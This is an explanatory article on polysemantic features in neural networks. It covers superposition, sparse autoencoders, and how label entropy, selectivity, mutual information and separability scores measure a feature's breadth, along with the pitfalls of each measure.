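# Polysemanticity in learned features: label entropy, activation rate and what makes a feature useful

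## Learned features and why one feature can respond to many classes

Polysemanticity is the tendency of a single unit in a neural network to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, a unit in an image classifier may become active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent concept. The distinction matters mostly in interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because a network would be far easier to describe if each unit had one meaning. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how broadly a unit responds. This is fairly easy, but it is much harder to determine what a broad response means.

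### Neurons as features

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and usually replaces a negative total with zero, using a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Training adjusts the weights to improve the classifier's answers. Nobody chooses what a particular neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

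A feature is a quantity computed inside a network, such as a neuron's activation, that is high for some inputs and low or zero for others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use a similarly broad definition, a scalar function of the input, which also includes weighted combinations of neurons. Usage varies, though. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered reserving "feature" for properties that people can understand, but worried that this would exclude useful structure for which nobody yet has a concept. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Here, a feature is the quantity inside the network, and a concept is a property of the input, such as a curved edge or a dog's snout.

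The usual first step in studying a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. A neuron's weights are hard to interpret because they refer to other neurons whose meaning is also unclear, but anyone can see what a row of pictures has in common. Olah and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In one early layer they found neurons whose top images reliably showed curves of a certain orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Images that activated these neurons moderately showed less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle. When the researchers rotated a top image, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also generated images from scratch by repeatedly changing pixels to raise a neuron's activation, and these images showed curves too.

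The additional tests matter because top images can mislead. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns among the top examples for randomly chosen directions about as often as for trained neurons. A theme in the top images suggests a hypothesis about the neuron, which images further down the ranking may not support.

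### A neuron with several meanings

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 is polysemantic, firing for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images generated to activate it contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing intermediate that all of these share. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the neuron detects some hidden commonality, such as the slight resemblance between headlights and eyes.

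A feature is polysemantic only if the inputs it responds to are unrelated. InceptionV1 also contains neurons that fire for dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately over several layers and then combines them. Such a neuron responds to two kinds of input, but both are dog heads, so it would be odd to call it polysemantic. Deciding whether a feature is polysemantic therefore requires judging which inputs belong together, as well as counting the kinds of input.

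Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to describe because a description has to cover connections as well as neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider these one at a time.

### Superposition

The way InceptionV1 handles cars suggests why training produces neurons that respond to several classes. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the information about cars over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Difficulty in telling cars from dogs cannot be the reason, because the network had already separated cars from everything else. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition and suggest that it lets the network store more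 concepts than it has neurons, with little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

The idea has a simple geometry. The activations of a layer with *m* neurons form a list of *m* numbers, that is, a vector in *m*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction $w_i$ in that space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the strength $f_i$ of its concept:

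$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

A space of *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of concepts *d* is larger than *m*, some of their directions must overlap, and reading off one concept will pick up traces of others. This is called interference. The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

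Shi and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand, with three concepts in two dimensions. The concepts' directions are 120° apart: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $w_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. To read a concept back, they take the dot product of *h* with its direction and replace negative results with zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others.

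| Concepts present | Vector *h* | Dot products with the three directions | Values read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the concept is recovered exactly. When two are present, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as for an empty input, so no readout method can distinguish the two cases.

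The readout's accuracy therefore depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each concept is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 2.9% of inputs contain exactly one concept and about 0.03% contain two or more, so the readout is wrong on roughly one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any concept. If each concept were present in half of inputs, the readout would be wrong on more than half of such inputs.

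The example also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. The two coordinates of *h* are the two neurons. The first takes the values 1, −½ and −½ for the three concepts, so each concept changes its value. Rotating the three directions together does not remove the polysemanticity, because there are only two axes.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. They generated artificial data with five concepts of varying importance and trained a small network to compress them into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This was a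 toy model, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of it carries over to real networks.

Superposition is the main explanation for polysemantic neurons, but there are others. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes how polysemantic neurons can form by chance, even when the network has enough neurons to represent each concept separately. The random initial weights may link two unrelated concepts to the same neuron, and training can preserve that link. Neurons can also look polysemantic merely because the network's feature directions, though perpendicular to each other, are not aligned with the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network.

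### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions that do not line up with neurons, inspecting neurons one by one is a poor way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network for finding these directions. Researchers train it on the activations of the network they want to study, without changing that network.

Let *x* be an activation vector. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a much longer list of numbers. Each of these is a weighted sum of the entries of *x* plus a constant, passed through a ReLU:

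$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the corresponding number, together with a constant vector *c*:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Rebuilding *x* from a longer list would be trivial without a further constraint. The constraint is sparsity: only a few of the numbers may be above zero for any given input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, imposed it by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error, and trained the SAE to make the average of the following as small as possible:

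$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second grows with the size of the activations, so training drives most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, without becoming any sparser. A common alternative, the top-k rule, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest encoder outputs for each input, setting the rest to zero.

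An SAE's learned directions form its dictionary. Each direction, together with its activation $f_i(x)$ on every input, is a latent. A latent is active on an input when its activation is above zero or, in some papers, above a small threshold. Latents are features in the same broad sense that neurons are, and many authors call them features.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One latent fired on both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents stayed inactive over a sample of ten million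 tokens.

The SAE training objective has terms for accuracy and sparsity but none for meaning, so latents are not guaranteed to be monosemantic, even though SAEs were designed to make them so. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from a mathematical model of the data that accuracy and sparsity pressures together produce polysemantic latents when concepts often occur together. Concepts can do so without being correlated. For example, two independent concepts that are each present in 80% of inputs will coincide in 64% of them.

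Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They imagine someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the combination would save words at first, but it would make a tree standing alone awkward to describe, which creates pressure towards separate words. In their experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features found by SAEs with some 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence of stability, but a stable latent can still be mixed, so each latent has to be checked separately.

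### One latent, fifty classes

Much of the evidence about breadth comes from SAEs trained on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP pairs an image network with a text network and gives a picture and its matching caption similar vectors. The pictures in these studies usually come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by class. The standard version has 1,000 classes, including hens, school buses and more than a hundred breeds of dog.

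Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE of this kind. Their version of CLIP divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers, which the SAE expands into 49,152 latents. Every image has a class label, and label entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread across those classes. It is zero when all the activation falls in one class and rises as the activation spreads over more. Some latents were very narrow, such as one for hens. Others responded to the colour yellow, netting, the printed word "MILK" or a style of picture, none of which belongs to any one class. The researchers could find no interpretation for many latents.

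*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out a similar ambiguity in language models, where a neuron that appears to mix several meanings may be responding to a word form they share, such as "bank", which can refer to the side of a river or a place that keeps money.

Suppose a latent fires on images from 50 ImageNet classes. It may respond to one attribute that all 50 share, as a latent for yellow would fire on lemons, school buses and taxis. Like 4e:55, it may have several unrelated triggers that together cover 50 classes. Or its firing may be noise, with no pattern that anyone can state. The class count is 50 in all three cases, so we cannot use it to distinguish them.

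## How the number of classes a feature responds to is measured

A plain count of classes poorly measures how broadly a feature responds. Suppose 90% of a latent's total activation falls on pictures of hens and the other 10% is spread evenly over 49 other classes. The count is 50, the same as for a latent that responds equally to 50 classes. Researchers therefore prefer measures that account for the size of the response to each class. For SAEs trained on CLIP, the usual measure is label entropy.

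### Label entropy

The calculation needs a set of labeled images and has three steps. First, add up the latent's activation over the images of each class *c*, which gives a total $s_c$. Second, divide each total by the sum of all the totals to get the class's share:

$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}}$$

Third, take the Shannon entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

A class with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Hugo Fry used label entropy on a vision SAE in 2024. Lim and colleagues credit him and give the formula in this form.

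For example, let a latent have a total activation of 180 on hens, 10 on roosters and 10 on partridges. The shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The first contributes 0.0948 and the others 0.1498 each, so the entropy is 0.39 nats. (The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural and the bit when its base is 2. The same latent has an entropy of 0.57 bits.)

Taking the exponential of the entropy converts it into an effective number of classes, which is easier to interpret. Here, 0.39 nats becomes 1.5 classes. A latent with equal shares in *k* classes has an entropy of ln *k* and an effective number of exactly *k*. On ImageNet, the entropy can range from 0 to 6.91 nats and the effective number from 1 to 1,000.

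The latent with 90% of its activation on hens and the rest spread over 49 classes has an effective number of 2.0, the same as a latent that divides its activation equally between hens and school buses. The effective number summarizes how broadly a latent responds, but only each class's share of the activation shows how it is distributed and over which classes.

### Choices that change the result

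Papers that report an entropy calculate it in different ways, and the results can differ greatly. For example, a latent might fire with a strength of 10 on 30 pictures of hens and with a strength of 1 on three pictures from each of 100 other classes. If we weight the classes by total activation, hens account for half and the effective number of classes is 20. If we count firings regardless of strength, hens account for only 30 of 330 and the effective number is 89. If we look only at the 30 images with the highest activation, they all show hens and the effective number is 1.

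Lim and colleagues weight images by activation, but only include each latent's reference images, which are the images that activate it most. Their entropy therefore describes the latent's strongest responses. The number of reference images also limits the entropy, since 16 images can come from at most 16 classes. The weaker responses left out of the calculation would still matter to someone who wanted to switch the latent off, because doing so would remove them too.

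*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) uses a count-based version of label entropy to study 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image network. The researchers made 500 simple pictures, each containing one to five objects, with 16 possible attributes: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each neuron they took the 30 pictures with the highest activation, counted how often each attribute occurred in them, and calculated the entropy of the counts. They treated the neurons with the lowest entropy as the most selective.

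The labels in this experiment overlap because every object has a shape, a colour and a position, and this changes what a low entropy means. If a neuron responds only to red, and its top pictures each contain one red object, with all shapes and positions equally common, then red accounts for a third of the counted attributes. The rest are divided equally among five shapes and five positions, so the effective number is 8.8 even though the neuron responds to only one attribute. A neuron that fires only for a red circle in the centre would have an effective number of 3. Ranking neurons by lowest entropy therefore puts specific combinations ahead of simple attributes. Some of the low-entropy neurons in the study did respond to combinations, including one with high activations for circles, squares, pink and red.

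Another choice is whether to count images or patches, since a CLIP latent can fire on any patch of an image. Lim and colleagues average a latent's activation over the patches when they select its reference images. In a separate analysis of which latents are typical of a class, they count the patches where a latent's activation exceeds 0.2. Both methods give more weight to large objects. Suppose a latent for yellow fires on 150 patches in each of ten pictures of school buses, and on 6 patches in each of ten pictures of lemons. The effective number of classes is 2 if we count images, but only 1.2 if we count patches, because buses then have 96% of the total.

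Classes of unequal size cause a similar distortion. A latent that fires at random will fire most often on the largest class, so its summed activation will look concentrated there. Calculating the shares from each class's average activation, or from the fraction of its images on which the latent fires, corrects for this. The correction hardly matters for ImageNet, whose classes are close in size, but it does matter for many other datasets.

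Some papers divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, to get a value between 0 and 1. This puts datasets on the same scale, but the same value corresponds to different numbers of classes in different datasets. A normalised entropy of 0.3 corresponds to 1.4 effective classes when there are three classes and to about 8 when there are 1,000. A latent that responds equally to seven unrelated ImageNet classes would have a normalised entropy below 0.3. The effective number is easier to interpret, since 7 means seven equal classes however many classes the dataset has.

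### Tokens and meanings

Text has no class labels, but the tokens in a language model's vocabulary can serve as classes. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) use a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to define a neuron's token entropy in *TopK Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they add up the neuron's activation wherever the token occurs and divide by *N*, the length of the whole text. They then convert the results to shares of their total and take the entropy, as before.

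They describe the quantity they calculate for each token as the neuron's mean response to it, but strictly, a mean would require dividing by the number of times the token occurs. They divide by *N*, which is the same for every token, so the division doesn't change the shares, and frequent tokens weigh more. A neuron that responds equally strongly to "the" and to a rare surname will therefore appear to respond mostly to "the".

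Takahashi and colleagues applied the measure to 24-layer language models that they had trained with sparsity built in, and to an ordinary model for comparison. The sparse models keep only the 64 largest activations at each position in all but the last two layers, so their neurons behave somewhat like the latents of a top-k SAE. In the ordinary model, average token entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, fell sharply around the sixth, and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the sparse models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, where it jumped. A model with 2,048 neurons per layer had lower values than one with 1,024.

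The jump in the last two layers is good evidence that the sparsity rule is responsible, because those layers don't have it. It is less clear how much the neurons' preferences changed. An ordinary neuron has some activation on nearly every token, so removing the small values would lower its entropy even if its strongest responses stayed the same. This effect can be large, since dropping the weak responses of the hen latent above took it from 20 effective classes to 1.

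Token entropy can be high even for a neuron that could easily have one meaning, such as one that fires on "work", "working", "job" and "employee". Takahashi and colleagues therefore add a second measure, semantic entropy. They select the tokens to which the neuron responds strongly and measure the similarity of each pair of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, as the cosine of the angle between them. They weight each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies, sort the similarities into 1,000 bins and take the entropy of the resulting histogram. Semantic entropy averaged 4.3 to 4.4 bits for ordinary neurons and 3.0 to 3.7 bits for the sparse models' neurons.

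A low semantic entropy is interpreted as a sign that the tokens belong together. But the histogram's entropy depends on how much the similarities vary, so a set of unrelated tokens would also get a low value if their similarities were all about equally low. A real family of words, with some near-synonyms and some looser relatives, could get a higher one. Telling the two cases apart requires the average similarity, so semantic entropy alone is not enough to decide that a neuron has one meaning.

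### Selectivity and mutual information

An older measure compares a unit's favourite class with all the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience, where researchers use similar indices for the responses of brain cells. The class selectivity index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

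where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class with the highest mean, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active on only one class and 0 for one whose mean activation is the same on every class. Morcos and colleagues also give units that never fire an index of 0, so in a histogram of the index dead units sit beside the broadest ones.

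They point out that the index is not a perfect measure of information, because a unit with a little information about every class would have a low value. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the unit's activation reduces one's uncertainty about the class, on average over all inputs:

$$I = H(\text{class}) - H(\text{class} \mid \text{activation})$$

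The measures are easy to compare for an idealised feature that has an activation of 1 on every image from *k* of 1,000 equal-sized classes and 0 on all other images.

| Classes *k* | Label entropy (nats) | Effective classes | Selectivity index | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.325 |
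| 500 | 6.21 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.693 |

In a dataset of 1,000 classes, the selectivity index barely changes when a feature responds to ten classes instead of one. The nine additional classes are averaged with the 990 that the feature does not respond to, so the mean of the rest is only 0.009. The index is more sensitive in datasets with fewer classes: with ten, responding to two classes instead of one lowers it from 1 to 0.8. A selectivity of 0.98 can therefore mean a nearly exclusive feature in one dataset and a feature that responds to ten classes in another.

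Label entropy has the opposite weakness, because many faint responses can outweigh a strong one. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 1 on hens and 0.1 on every other ImageNet class. Its selectivity index is 0.82, because it responds ten times as strongly to hens as to any other class. But the faint responses to the other 999 classes add up to 99% of its total activation, so its label entropy is 6.89 nats and its effective number of classes is 986. SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so this is less of a problem for them than for ordinary neurons. Comparing the label entropy of latents and neurons can therefore mislead unless one checks how much of the difference comes from faint activations.

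Mutual information increases with *k* until the feature fires on half of the classes, then falls. When the one-class feature fires, it removes all 6.91 nats of uncertainty about the class. But it fires on only one image in a thousand, and knowing that it didn't fire on the others provides almost no information. The 500-class feature removes only 0.69 nats, but it does so on every image. Mutual information therefore ranks broad features above a perfect class detector. This makes it useful for measuring how much a feature contributes to identifying classes in general, but not for finding features with one meaning. Mutual information depends on both how often the feature fires and how the firings are divided among classes, whereas label entropy depends only on the division.

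The two can give opposite impressions of a real network. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the activations during training. With batch normalisation, the units had much lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class. Someone with only the first result might conclude that batch normalisation had removed class information from individual units, when in fact it had led the units to carry information about more classes. (Whether selective units matter more to a network's predictions is a separate question, which has to be settled by ablation.)

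### Separating concepts by activation level

The measures so far either add up activations or average them, which loses information about the levels at which a feature fires. For example, a neuron might respond to sports news with activations near 2 and to business news with activations near 8. It responds to both topics, but a reader could tell the topic of a text from the neuron's activation.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, developed a score that takes the levels into account. For each of *k* concepts, they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of the neuron's activation over inputs with that concept. They then average the distributions to get a mixture *M* and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

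$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, because the mixture is then the same as each of them, and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 k$ bits when they do not overlap. A neuron's separability score is the square root of the ratio of the divergence to this maximum, so it lies between 0 and 1. A layer's score is the average over its neurons.

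Fereidouni and colleagues used the score to compare Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with SAEs trained on it, using five datasets labeled with concepts such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions. The SAEs scored higher than the model on all five, and the SAE with about 65,000 latents scored higher than the one with about 16,000. On DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 types, the scores were 0.41 for the model's own neurons, 0.62 for the smaller SAE and 0.68 for the larger one. The difference was smallest for emotions, where the scores were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45.

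A simpler comparison supported the same conclusion. The researchers picked the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each part of speech and measured how much the sets overlapped. About 38% of these neurons were common to all four parts of speech in the model itself, compared with about 18% in the smaller SAE, so some mixing evidently remains in SAEs.

It is unclear how much of the increase in the separability score comes from latents responding to fewer concepts. When all concepts count equally, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mutual information between the concept and the activation, so it has the same tendency to favour broad features. For example, if we include the inputs on which a neuron is silent, a neuron that is fully on for one of the 14 DBpedia types and off for the rest would score 0.31, while one that is on for seven types would score 0.51. Fereidouni and colleagues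 avoid this result by automatically giving a score of 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to a single concept.

The rule rightly gives the top score to a neuron that responds to a single concept, but the score drops sharply with a second concept. A neuron that is on for two of the 14 types gets 0.39. A layer's average score can therefore rise sharply when a few more of its neurons fire for only one concept, and sparse latents would be expected to include more such neurons. The published averages do not show how much of the SAEs' advantage comes from the rule and how much from better separation among neurons that respond to several concepts.

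Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a neuron with clearly distinct activation levels for several concepts may still be considered monosemantic. On the more usual definition it is polysemantic, because it responds to unrelated concepts. The neuron with activations near 2 for sports and near 8 for business would be easy to decode, but a list of the texts that activate it would contain both topics. "Separability" is a good name for this property, and it seems better not to equate it with monosemanticity.

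### The labels decide what counts as broad

All these measures need someone to supply the categories. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) names this as the main limitation of the Jensen–Shannon score, and it applies equally to label entropy. Some scores avoid labels. For example, the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the images that activate a latent with each other.

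Label entropy depends on how finely a dataset divides its classes. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, so a latent that responds equally to every dog and to nothing else has a label entropy of 4.77 nats and an effective number of classes of 118. By this measure it is broader than a latent that responds to 100 unrelated classes, even though "dog" is a very simple concept. The same latent would have an entropy of zero on a dataset with a single class for dogs.

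*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes an SAE latent that fired very often on several kinds of gull and almost never on buntings, warblers or hummingbirds. If each kind of gull has its own label, the latent looks broad, though its concept is narrow and coherent. Another latent in the same SAE fired on more varied birds and seemed to respond to an attribute of the head and throat. A measure that treats all labels as equally different doesn't reflect that the gulls resemble each other more than the second latent's birds do.

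Lim and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the label standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the class numbers of a latent's reference images. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and related classes tend to have nearby numbers. In their example, a latent for dogs would have a high label entropy but a low standard deviation, because the breeds are close together in the list. A latent for the colour blue would have high values of both, because blue things are spread throughout the list.

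The usual numbering of ImageNet places the 118 dog breeds consecutively, so a latent that responds equally to all of them has a standard deviation of about 34, compared with about 289 for one that responds equally to all 1,000 classes. The numbering is less helpful for man-made objects, which are listed almost alphabetically, so an acoustic guitar is next to an accordion but more than a hundred places away from an electric guitar. Even a perfect ordering would not separate a latent for blue from one that fires on several unrelated things, since both would have high entropy and a high standard deviation.

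One could also merge related classes and calculate the entropy again. If all 118 breeds became one class, the entropy of the dog latent would fall to zero, while a latent for yellow that covers 50 non-dog classes would stay at 3.91 nats. But the result would still depend on someone's judgment about which classes belong together.

Labels can be missing as well as too fine. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the high-entropy neurons had no visible pattern in their top pictures, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues did not conclude that these neurons were meaningless. A neuron for fur or faces would have had nothing to respond to in 500 pictures of circles and squares, so its top 30 would have been more or less arbitrary.

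### A trend that did not survive

The choice of labels and the use of cut-offs both contributed to a result that Roy, Misra and colleagues later withdrew. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), they used SAEs to analyze the six layers of a Mamba model, a kind of network that reads a sequence step by step while updating an internal state. They had trained the model on about 21 years of daily stock-market data. Their labels were three market conditions: bull, bear and sideways.

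One study measured how often each latent fired in each of three conditions, converted the three rates into shares, and divided the entropy of the shares by its maximum, ln 3. Latents counted as polysemantic if the result was above 0.7 and monosemantic if it was below 0.3. An earlier version of the study reported a change across layers, with 251 polysemantic latents in the second layer and 66 monosemantic ones in the last.

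Cut-offs like these can put nearly identical latents in different categories. A latent whose firing is split 72%, 18% and 10% across three conditions has a normalised entropy of 0.706 and counts as polysemantic, while one with a split of 73%, 17% and 10% has an entropy of 0.693 and does not. Many people would consider even the first latent fairly selective, since nearly three quarters of its firing occurs in one condition. If most entropies lie just above a cut-off in one layer and just below it in the next, the number of polysemantic latents will fall sharply even though the entropies have barely changed.

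A more serious problem was that the statistical model that assigned the market-condition labels used variables that the network also received as inputs. The network also had an additional output trained to predict the conditions, which directly trained the network to separate them. When Roy and colleagues removed three inputs that overlapped with the definition of the labels, switched off the additional output and repeated the analysis, the trend disappeared. Average normalised entropy was between 0.94 and 0.97 in every layer, and only one of the 409 active latents across the six layers was monosemantic.

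Roy and colleagues blame the original trend on both the cut-offs and the contaminated training. Their figures suggest that the training mattered more. When they applied the old cut-offs to the new model, every layer had between 64 and 68 polysemantic latents, so the cut-offs alone did not produce a trend. The cut-offs did make the original trend look cleaner than it was, and it would have been safer to report each layer's average entropy, as the revised study does.

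Latents with a normalised entropy near 1 may still have had a coherent meaning, because the labels covered only three conditions. One latent in the last layer had a correlation of 0.79 with a financial stress index published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, although the index was not among the model's inputs. Roy and colleagues think this latent may simply reflect price volatility, which the model did receive. Volatility is still a recognisable concept, but none of the three labels covered it.

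## How activation rate and entropy together sort features

A latent that fires on every picture of a hen and nothing else has a label entropy of zero, and so does a latent that fires on only one picture of a hen, but only the first is useful for finding hens. The two differ in activation rate, the fraction of inputs on which a latent is active. Papers also call this frequency or density. Lim and colleagues call it "sparsity", which is confusing because a latent with high sparsity in this sense fires often.

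Rate and entropy constrain each other. A feature that fires on a tenth of a varied dataset must fire on many classes, while a feature that has fired five times can have fired on at most five classes. Some of the pattern in any plot of entropy against rate therefore comes from arithmetic, not from what the network has learned.

### The lowest entropy that a rate allows

The following derivation uses only the definitions and does not come from a published paper. Suppose a dataset has *C* classes of equal size. A feature fires on a fraction *p* of all images and on a fraction $r_c$ of the images in class *c*. Each class makes up 1/*C* of the dataset, so the images of class *c* on which the feature fires make up $r_c/C$ of it. Dividing by *p* gives the share of the feature's firings that fall in class *c*:

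$$q_c = \frac{r_c}{Cp} \le \frac{1}{Cp}$$

The inequality holds because the feature cannot fire on more than all the images in a class. If we count firings regardless of their strength, the label entropy is the average of $-\ln q_c$, weighted by the shares. No share exceeds 1/(*Cp*), so every term in this average is at least ln(*Cp*), and

$$H = \sum_c q_c\,(-\ln q_c) \ge \ln(Cp)$$

The effective number of classes is therefore at least *Cp*. With 1,000 classes, a feature that fires on 1% of images covers at least 10 effective classes, and one that fires on 10% covers at least 100. A feature that fires on 0.1% of images or fewer could fire only on images from one class.

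A latent that fires on every dog in ImageNet and on nothing else has a rate of 11.8% and an effective number of 118, the lowest that its rate allows. We should therefore compare a frequent latent's entropy with ln(*Cp*), the lower bound set by its rate, as well as with zero.

When classes differ in size and the largest makes up a fraction *s* of the dataset, the entropy is at least ln(*p*/*s*). This matters for text, where token frequencies are very uneven. If the word "the" made up 4% of a text, a neuron could fire on 4% of tokens and still have a token entropy of zero.

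The limit also depends on what counts as one input. Lim and colleagues' latents can fire on any of an image's 196 patches, and a latent counts as active in the image if it is positive on at least one of them. A latent that fired on 0.1% of patches at random would be active in about 18% of images, so it would have to cover at least 178 effective classes when activation is counted by image.

The limit fails if we weight firings by their strength. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 images from each of 1,000 classes, and a latent fires on 10% of the 100,000 images. It fires with a strength of 100 on all 100 hens and with a strength of 0.1 on 9,900 images spread evenly over the other classes. Counting firings gives an effective number of nearly 1,000 classes. Weighting them by activation gives 2.5, which is below the limit of 100, because the hen images account for 91% of the total activation.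 The weighted effective number still has a weaker limit. It is at least *Cp* multiplied by the ratio of the latent's mean activation when it fires to its largest activation. Here that ratio is about 0.011, so the limit is only 1.1 classes.

A latent's activation rate does not limit an entropy calculated only from its top images. If the 16 images with the highest activation are all hens, the entropy is zero, even if the latent also fires on half of the dataset. A frequent latent can therefore have a low entropy in Lim and colleagues' plots, which use only top images.

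### Features that have fired only a few times

The number of firings, *n*, sets the opposite limit. A feature that has fired *n* times has fired on at most *n* classes, so its entropy is at most ln *n*, whether or not we weight the firings. A feature that fires at random and has fired five times will usually have hit five different classes, which gives an entropy of 1.61 nats and an effective number of 5. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, its normalised entropy is only 0.23, so it looks very selective and would count as monosemantic under the cut-off of 0.3 that Roy and colleagues used in their first analysis. Any feature with seven or fewer firings would pass that cut-off on 1,000 classes, whatever it had fired on.

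The simplest remedy is to ignore features that fire too few times. A feature that fires at random 100 times on 1,000 classes has an effective number of about 94, so nobody would mistake it for a class detector. But the minimum number of firings has to suit the dataset. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a perfect detector of one class would fire 50 times, and a minimum of 100 would exclude it.

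Shuffling the labels is a better test. It moves the class labels at random among the images but leaves the feature's activations, and therefore its rate, unchanged. Repeating this many times shows what entropy to expect if the feature's firings had no connection to the classes. For five firings, the shuffled entropy is almost always 1.61 nats, so a feature that fires on five different classes is no more selective than chance. A feature with all five firings on hens is clearly selective, since the odds of five random firings all landing in the same class are about one in a trillion.

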